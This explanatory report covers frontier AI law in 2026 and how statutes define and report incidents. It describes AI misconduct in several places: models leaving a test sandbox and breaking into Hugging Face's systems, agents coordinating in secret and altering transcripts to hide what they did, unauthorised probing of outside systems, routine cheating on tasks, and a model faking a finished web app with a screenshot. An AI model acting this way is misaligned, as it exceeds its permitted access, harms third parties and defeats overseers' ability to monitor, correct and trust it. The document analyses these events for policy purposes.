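# Designing Laws That Make Powerful AI Hard to Misuse, Hard to Lose Control of, and Open to Audit

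## The goals, the tools of law and the rules in force

Frontier AI law is the set of rules governments apply to the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024, California's governor signed a narrower state law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed within a year. The US Congress has passed no equivalent, and the federal government has relied mainly on an executive order and a voluntary accord with six companies. Lawmakers want these rules to make powerful systems hard to use for mass harm, keep developers in control of what they build, and let outsiders check both.

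### Frontier models, weights and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The same model can write software, summarize a contract or answer a question about chemistry. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually go by the amount of computation used to train a model, that is, to adjust it repeatedly until its outputs improve. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. The state laws put extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

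Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's study of nine frontier AI frameworks, describes weights as parameters that scale the signals inside a neural network and so determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Nearly every framework in the study therefore requires developers to guard the weights against theft.

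Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models and change it, including by undoing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies have spread. A regulator who wants to prevent harm from one therefore has to act before the developer publishes it.

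US federal documents have used the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order changing the official term, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. State laws still use "artificial intelligence".

### Three goals and three tools

Misuse means a person using an AI system to cause harm. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A defender can use such findings to repair the flaws, but an attacker could use them to break into a hospital's network. The law usually deals with such an attacker through a conduct rule, which forbids or requires an act and which the authorities enforce after a breach. Many conduct rules that cover AI misuse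 are older than the technology. US law has long made it a crime to break into a computer, whatever tool the intruder uses. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize such cases where the intruder uses AI.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developer's or user's intent in ways they cannot promptly stop or correct. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed that month that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without authorization. The targets of OpenAI's models included US and Australian government websites. Such incidents happened while the companies were testing their own models, so a criminal law aimed at malicious users would hardly have applied. People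 who worry most about control therefore tend to favour a check before the model goes into use. The strictest version is a licence, an official permission without which the activity is unlawful. Dario Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with his company's proposal, proposes following aviation. Authorities test an aircraft before it carries passengers, and he thinks they should be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model that fails its tests.

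A reported dispute at OpenAI illustrates the goal of outside checking. Staff warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases, according to a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that Lau and colleagues summarize. The public learned of the dispute from journalists. Disclosure duties would oblige a company to publish its safety plans and test results or to report accidents to the state, but the information would still come mainly from the company itself. An audit adds an independent person who compares the company's statements with information that is not public.

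Goals and legal tools do not match one to one. Licensing can address both misuse and loss of control, since an authority could reject one model because it coaches users through making a weapon and another because it repeatedly escapes its test environment. Conduct rules can also help prevent loss of control. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on containing models to a federal bill after a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A containment rule binds the developer whether or not the law requires a licence.

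Audits have the widest reach. An auditor can try to get weapons advice out of a model, check whether staff can shut it down in a drill, and compare the company's published safety plan with its internal logs. Amodei wants qualified third parties to test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. But auditors can only report what they find, so someone else needs the power to act on it. A licensing authority, in turn, needs test results to make sensible decisions. Proposals for strong regulation therefore usually combine the tools.

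Lawmakers also choose among tools according to how much they know. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so binding rules might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws first, as a way to gather evidence. He now thinks there is enough evidence to justify binding regulation. Amodei runs one of the companies that such rules would bind, so he has both inside knowledge of the risks and a stake in the rules. The Trump administration has drawn the opposite conclusion, and the June order attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

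CSIS found that the most demanding American state bills failed, while modest ones that stayed close to what companies already did became law. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed Wiener's much lighter SB 53 a year later. The three state laws enacted so far all center on transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk) and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

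### The parts of a legal duty

Whatever the tool, the drafters of a legal duty have to settle seven matters: the harm to prevent, who owes the duty, what triggers it, what that person or company must then do, what evidence will show whether they did it, who decides, and the sanction for a breach. If the drafters leave one open, a court or an agency will have to fill the gap, or the duty will be hard to enforce.

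From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the statutory wording, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the fines, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the offices in charge.

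| Part | New York's 72-hour report |
|---|---|
| Harm | Death or bodily injury, for instance after loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights |
| Duty-holder | Every frontier developer, large or not |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident |
| Required act | A report to the state within 72 hours |
| Evidence | The report itself, which is exempt from the state's public records law |
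| Decision-maker | A new state office known as DIGIT oversees the reports; a unit under the attorney general enforces the law |
| Sanction | A fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations |

Suppose thieves copy a developer's weights on a Monday, and on Thursday someone uses the stolen model in an attack that kills a person. The wording on stolen weights covers theft that "results in death or bodily injury", so the reporting duty is triggered on Thursday. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, differs in its trigger and its deadline. It does not require actual harm, so the theft might already count on Monday, and it gives the developer 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. These changes bring the purpose of the reporting duty closer to early warning than to accident investigation.

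The duty to report incidents is weakest on evidence, because the company that had the incident also writes the report, and a state office cannot follow up on an incident it never hears about. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws partly address this by also letting members of the public report incidents.

### The forms a rule can take

The same duty can appear in several legal forms, which differ in who writes them, how hard they are to change and what happens to a company that ignores them.

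A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone within its terms, and courts enforce it. Amending it requires going back to the legislature, and Amodei estimates that Congress can take several years to act. The three state laws are statutes. The latest is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as reported in WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The EU's AI Act is also a statute, although EU lawyers call it a "regulation", their term for a type of statute that applies directly in every member state.

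In American usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under authority from the legislature. Regulations cover details that legislators cannot foresee or do not want to set for years at a time. Under the June discussion draft, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could have set the criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial" enough to require a new public report. An agency can revise such a rule without a new vote in Congress, but only within the limits of the statute.

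A code of practice is a guide to meeting a legal duty, with more detail than the law itself. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models, which includes a chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others must show it in some other way. This gives the code more weight than an ordinary guideline.

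Licence conditions are requirements that an authority attaches to a permission. For example, a developer may have to store its weights in a facility that meets a certain security standard. If the holder breaks a condition, the authority can suspend or withdraw the permission, which a company may fear more than a fine. None of the three state laws licenses frontier models, but licensing has advanced further for the people who check them. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

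A voluntary pledge rests on reputation and goodwill. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Its provisions include internal controls and outside auditors, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as self-regulation. The signatories later agreed on dates, and each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Of the seven parts of a duty, the accord has a duty-holder, a required act and now a deadline. It has no legal sanction, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that it sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

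An executive order fits none of these forms neatly. It is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it binds private companies only as far as existing law allows. The June order told agencies to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. In the same section, Trump stated that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not tell what participating companies had agreed to.

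The word "voluntary" can also understate the pressure on a company when the government has other powers it could use. CSIS reports that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the federal government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) even say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

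Voluntary pledges can become legal duties. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges that included safety frameworks. Less than a year and a half later, California enacted a law requiring large developers to publish such a framework.

### The main instruments in December 2026

The least settled rules are those before Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Three federal proposals on frontier models were under consideration in early December. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes its original version, which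 Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. In Europe, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, a category separate from general-purpose models (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

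| Instrument | Date | Legal status on 6 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024 | Binding EU regulation, applying in stages | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | State statute, in effect since January 2026 | Chip Dispatch |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | State statute, takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open | EconoTimes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | State statute, starts in 2027 | WGLT |
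| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Binds federal agencies; voluntary for developers | The White House |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary pledge by six companies; first deadlines 31 December 2026 | Stan |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed 23 July 2026, since revised | Pending House proposal, not law | Ripon Advance |
| MONITOR Act | New in early December 2026 | Pending Senate bill, not law | Hashim and colleagues |
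| SAFE AI Act | New in early December 2026 | House discussion draft, not law | Hashim and colleagues |

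## Defining the harms the law is meant to prevent

A court cannot apply a legislator's general worry that an AI model will help someone kill a large number of people. A judge has to know how many deaths are enough, what the model must have done, how closely its actions must be connected to the deaths and, if nobody has died yet, how likely the deaths must be. Drafters therefore split the worry into elements that lawyers can prove or disprove one at a time. Each added element narrows the law, because the authorities usually have to prove all of them.

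American frontier AI laws rely on definitions of "catastrophic risk", which covers the disasters a developer must plan for, and "critical safety incident", which covers the events it must report. The second definition uses the term "catastrophic risk", so a threshold that legislators chose for planning also affects which events developers must report to the government.

### Catastrophic risk, phrase by phrase

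The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California's SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a "single incident" in which the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill, which has not become law.

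Fifty-one serious injuries would meet the bill's high threshold even if no one died, but 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would not, because the bill counts casualties and damage separately. Property includes intangible property, such as trade secrets, but not the value of shares. Without that exception, a minor hack that knocked 1% off the value of a $1 trillion company would count as a $10 billion catastrophe. The definition excludes harms that neither injure people nor damage property, however many people they affect, so it would not cover AI-written forgeries that swung a national election.

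The words "single incident" matter most for harm that accumulates. In July 2025, SB 53 still covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though with a higher threshold of 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Suppose a model breaks into 1,000 companies over a month and costs each of them $2 million. Under the older wording, a lawyer could have counted the $2 billion in total losses as one course of conduct. Under "single incident", the developer can argue that there were 1,000 incidents, each far below the threshold.

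The definition sets no numerical thresholds for probability or causation. "Foreseeable and material" excludes dangers that no reasonable developer would have anticipated and those too remote to matter, but a court would have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death is material. To "materially contribute" to harm is less than to cause it alone, so a model still falls within the definition when a terrorist chooses to release a pathogen, if the model's help made a real difference. The developer's part can lie in "development, storage, use, or deployment". Storage covers a model that thieves copy from a poorly guarded server, and use covers one that the company runs internally and has never released.

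The two texts differ on weapons. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, refers to "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The House bill refers to assistance "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons. A model that corrects a beginner's mistakes may not provide expert-level assistance, but it could still meet the House bill's wording because libraries don't offer that service.

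Both texts exclude information that anyone can find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model assembles facts from scattered public papers into a workable plan that is not itself public. The developer and the authorities would probably disagree about whether the plan and the papers are substantially similar.

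For cyberattacks and crimes, the House bill requires conduct "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention". The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, and the model must do something that would make a person guilty of one of them. The oversight condition separates an AI system that attacks on its own from a criminal who uses AI as a tool. A hacker who directs a model through every step of a ruinous attack generally falls outside California's definition. The July 2025 draft had included models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The federal bill would bring back some human-directed attacks by referring to cyber weapons, a term not defined in its definitions section. "Meaningful" is also open to argument, for instance when an employee approves hundreds of actions an hour without reading them.

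The category for evading control doesn't require a crime. A model that keeps running after its operators order it to stop, and disables a hospital network as a result, could qualify if enough patients were harmed. But an ordinary malfunction can fit none of the categories. Suppose a model running a city's water treatment without supervision misreads a sensor and poisons 60 people. It didn't attack a computer, it lacked the intent that murder normally requires, and it didn't evade control, because it was doing the job its operators gave it.

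The definition also excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military strike planned with a frontier model, but this exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded too if the model did not materially contribute to it. This protects a developer whose model only drafted emails for a company whose separate control software failed.

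The bill goes beyond California's law by setting a standard for how much catastrophic risk is tolerable. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 10,000 deaths has an expected loss of ten lives. If its medical uses would probably save 1,000 lives, the precautions would pass by this calculation. The result depends heavily on the estimates, and a developer has reason to be optimistic about its own product.

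The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths or injuries. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The election forgeries could qualify, and so could the water failure if many cities relied on the same faulty model. This breadth makes the definition harder to apply, because a developer can more easily estimate whether an accident might kill 50 people than whether it would significantly affect society.

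The Act uses a separate term, "serious incident", which covers only events that have already happened. These are a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough to require a report, so the European threshold is far lower than 50 casualties.

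### The Hugging Face break-in

An attack on Hugging Face soon tested these definitions. On 16 July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models, including an unreleased one, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and they left the test environment to look for the test's answers elsewhere. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped them days before OpenAI traced the attack to its test.

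In late August, OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published separate investigations. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working independently) had coordinated in secret and about 700 had joined the attack. Some tried to hide what they had done, and the investigators found none that had alerted OpenAI. The outside team examined only a small part of the episode, so its account may understate what happened.

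Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the state laws to the July event. They point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) matches California's wording clause for clause. Only California's law was in force at the time, although New York's governor had signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The table therefore shows how the definitions in the New York and Illinois laws and the federal bill would have applied.

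| Reportable event | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, text of 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights | Not met: requires death or bodily injury | No harm required, but the accounts of the break-in do not describe this |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Not met: far below the scale | Not met: far below the scale |
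| Loss of control of a frontier model | Not met: requires death or bodily injury | Probably met: no harm required |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable | Arguable |

In California, only the clause on deception could have applied. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had done this, because public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their efforts. The August findings supply much of the missing evidence. Basu reports that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts investigators examined.

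The clause does not apply to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as exempting the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. The wording supports them, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and there is no sign that it planned for an attack on a real company.

The event must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. The break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so a lawyer would have to argue from what it revealed about future attacks. That argument has some force, because the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks among its catastrophic mechanisms and several hundred agents had just carried one out. But the law does not specify how large an increase is material.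 A company would have to judge that before deciding whether to report, even though the report is supposed to help the government make the same judgment.

California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke more than two weeks before the outside investigators published their evidence of concealment. The office later told the site that the law does not require AI companies to report every computer security breach. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the hack.

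The loss-of-control clause in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would probably have required a report, because OpenAI meant to confine its models and they spent hours attacking another company without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI could still argue that it never lost control, since it had failed to watch the models but could have switched them off at any time. The bill's definitions section does not define loss of control, so a court would have to decide whether this counts.

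The EU Act gives a less certain result. Nobody died, and the critical infrastructure category would apply only if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure and the disruption was irreversible. Theft of personal data might breach duties that protect fundamental rights, but KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether the intruders had taken any customer data. The remaining category, serious harm to property, is arguable. OpenAI could also object that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and the unreleased model was not on it. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, is clearer because it provides for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model, including cyberattacks.

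### How California narrowed its definition

An earlier version of SB 53 would probably have covered the break-in. In July 2025 the bill still covered loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", and Hugging Face had to spend money responding to the attack. The deception clause did not yet require proof of increased catastrophic risk. Unauthorized access to model weights was reportable even if nobody was hurt.

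Legislators then cut all three back. In a second analysis of the bill, for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns". One change limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". About ten months later, the old wording on property damage and the old deception clause would have been the two strongest grounds for requiring a report from OpenAI.

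Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress at the time, so he had a political interest in making that claim. The drafting history of SB 53 supports the more limited point that even a law focused on transparency could have required a report if legislators had kept its original definition of an incident.

California may now strengthen SB 53. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the bill, supports it, arguing that it would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been from the start. For now, the 2025 incident definition remains in force.

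### Waiting for harm or reporting near misses

A harm-based definition is easy to apply because it leaves out near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Doctors and police officers can establish that someone died, and a company's lawyers do not have to debate whether a model intended to deceive anyone. The state also receives few reports, so a small office can read them all.

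The drawback is that the reports come late and may add little. Arnold and Llerena argue that if only mass casualties or enormous losses trigger a report, the government will usually know about the event already. A lack of reports is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either a year without incidents or a year of escapes that injured nobody. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

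Other events that summer show how much can fall below a harm threshold. After OpenAI's announcement, the public learned that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Reuters then linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents. A company that voluntarily discloses such an incident attracts scrutiny that a competitor can avoid by staying silent.

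Near-miss definitions have the opposite problem: they can cover too much. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so a duty to report every deceptive act could overwhelm an agency with trivial cases. If each agent's misconduct had counted separately, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in could have produced about 1,200 reports. Companies might also look less carefully for problems, because a developer that tests its models thoroughly finds more near misses than one that barely tests them, and would look worse in the official count.

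Aviation regulators limit the number of reports by listing the events that must be reported. In the United States, an aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. The operator does not have to judge whether the event shows an increased risk of a crash. This works partly because engineers know from long experience which failures come before accidents. AI developers have much less experience of this kind.

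To adapt the approach to a younger technology, Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. They would also look for events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or expose failures of safety and security. This wide definition would apply to short, simple reports, while heavier duties would apply to a narrower set of events. Companies could combine less urgent events in periodic reports, and an agency could stop requiring reports of a type of event once experts understood it well. Minimum testing requirements would prevent developers from avoiding reports by not looking for problems.

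The case for requiring companies to report incidents before anyone dies is strongest for stolen weights and loss of control. A developer cannot get stolen weights back, and a model that breaks out of a test may do so again when more is at stake. Deception is harder to legislate for, because small acts of cheating are so common that drafters need some test of seriousness. The current test is whether the deception increased catastrophic risk, which a company can rarely determine in the first days after an incident.

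### Redrafting the loss-of-control clause

The House bill lists "loss of control of such model" as a reportable incident and leaves the meaning open. A redraft could replace the general idea with events that an engineer can check in a log:

> "Loss of control" means that a frontier model, without permission from its developer, enters or alters a computer system that belongs to someone else, or continues an activity after an authorized person has ordered it to stop. Conduct during a test counts unless the owner of the affected system agreed to it in advance. An event counts even if it causes no injury or damage. A developer may report events with a common cause together.

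In the Hugging Face case, the models entered another company's systems without OpenAI's permission. The testing exception does not apply because Hugging Face never agreed to take part, so OpenAI would have had to report the incident even though nobody was injured. It could have covered all 700 agents in a single report, since they were pursuing the same test answers. Nobody would have had to decide whether the agents meant to deceive OpenAI or whether the attack increased the risk of a catastrophe.

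Arnold and Llerena recount the second case, which comes from METR. A model asked to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. It tried to pass off false work as real, but it did not enter anyone else's system or ignore an order to stop, so the developer would have nothing to report under this clause. Researchers might still want to study the episode, and a periodic summary would be enough for that.

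The redrafted clause would not have applied if the 1,200 agents had coordinated in secret but never left OpenAI's own network, although the episode would still have alarmed many safety researchers. The clause might also produce too many reports once a model is on sale. An AI office assistant that opens a folder on a client's server by mistake has entered someone else's system, and a popular product could do that thousands of times a day. Drafters could let developers count such minor events in a quarterly summary and require individual reports only for intrusions that someone had to step in to stop.

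## Deciding which companies and models are covered

An incident clause has no effect on a company the law doesn't cover. Legislators have to decide which companies and models to cover before anyone knows which models will prove dangerous, so they rely on things they can measure early. Most use the amount of computation used to train a model, the size or spending of the company behind it, or both. A few also look at what a model can do in tests.

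### The thresholds in laws and bills

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold in force. Article 51 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The FRONTIER Act keeps the American state laws' threshold of 10²⁶, ten times higher. Soon after California enacted SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above that threshold.

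Company thresholds then separate the largest developers from the rest. SB 53's $500 million revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. The 22 July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has two tiers, and a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to fall into either. Companies in the lower tier would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that they follow it. Those in the upper tier would also need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), a private body, to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

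Two California bills introduced on 7 December 2026 use tests based on research spending instead of revenue. AB 1 would reserve its strictest duties for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). It would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10²⁵, as Mowshowitz notes. SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would limit how the biggest developers use computing power for AI research. Its spending test counts computing and staff pay, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). The bill targets five companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

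| Law or bill | Training compute, in operations | Company test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
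| California AB 1 (bill) | 10²⁵ | More than $100 million a year on frontier AI research |
| California SB 27 (bill) | More than 10²⁵ | More than $1 billion on frontier AI research in 12 months |

Revenue is easy to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities, but it is a poor guide to what a laboratory is building. A developer that spends $5 billion a year and sells $400 million of services does not count as "large" in California. A laboratory that kept its models for its own use could stay out of both federal tiers however much it spent. Spending tests catch such companies. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has only spending thresholds. It covers a company once it has spent $100 million or more within a year, provided that at least one of its models cost $5 million, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

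### Estimating a model's training compute

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

> compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

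Suppose two developers each train a model on 20 trillion tokens.

| Active parameters | Calculation | Operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (US)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

With that much text, a model crosses the EU threshold at about 83 billion active parameters and the American one at about 833 billion. A developer knows both inputs before training starts, so legal duties can begin before the model exists. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, that it is fairly easy to measure and verify, and that a compute threshold automatically exempts small companies because they can't afford the biggest training runs.

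The formula describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that this later training used about 1% of total training compute when legislators first proposed compute thresholds. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share at 10% to 20%. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count later training, which can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. A model with 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining stays below the American threshold if later training makes up 10% of the total, but crosses it if the share is 20%.

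Other items are harder to classify. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation that generated artificial training data, or a failed run that it had to restart. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computation that customers use might also count as training. Each question has several reasonable answers. If states choose different ones, the same model could count as a frontier model in California but not in Illinois, and a developer near the threshold would have an incentive to pick the most favourable method.

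### When compute is a poor guide to danger

The same number of training operations produces a more capable model each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient designs and better data. OpenAI's small model o3-mini, for example, matched the mathematics and coding skills of a full-size model the company had released a few months earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that o3-mini took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

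Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its co-sponsors, but this kind of progress is one of their two main concerns about the bill. They think a new model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can probably already beat larger models that are several months older. A company could then do its AI research with small models that the bill's limits don't cover.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, widens the gap. Training a small model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below every threshold in the table. The small model may still keep much of the larger model's skill in a narrow field such as virology. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts a model's original training run and later modifications, but does not mention the computation behind a separate model whose answers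 it was trained on. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

A threshold based on training computation also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one big model just because each took less computation to train. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging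 Face, so the number of copies a developer can run should be considered along with the size of the model.

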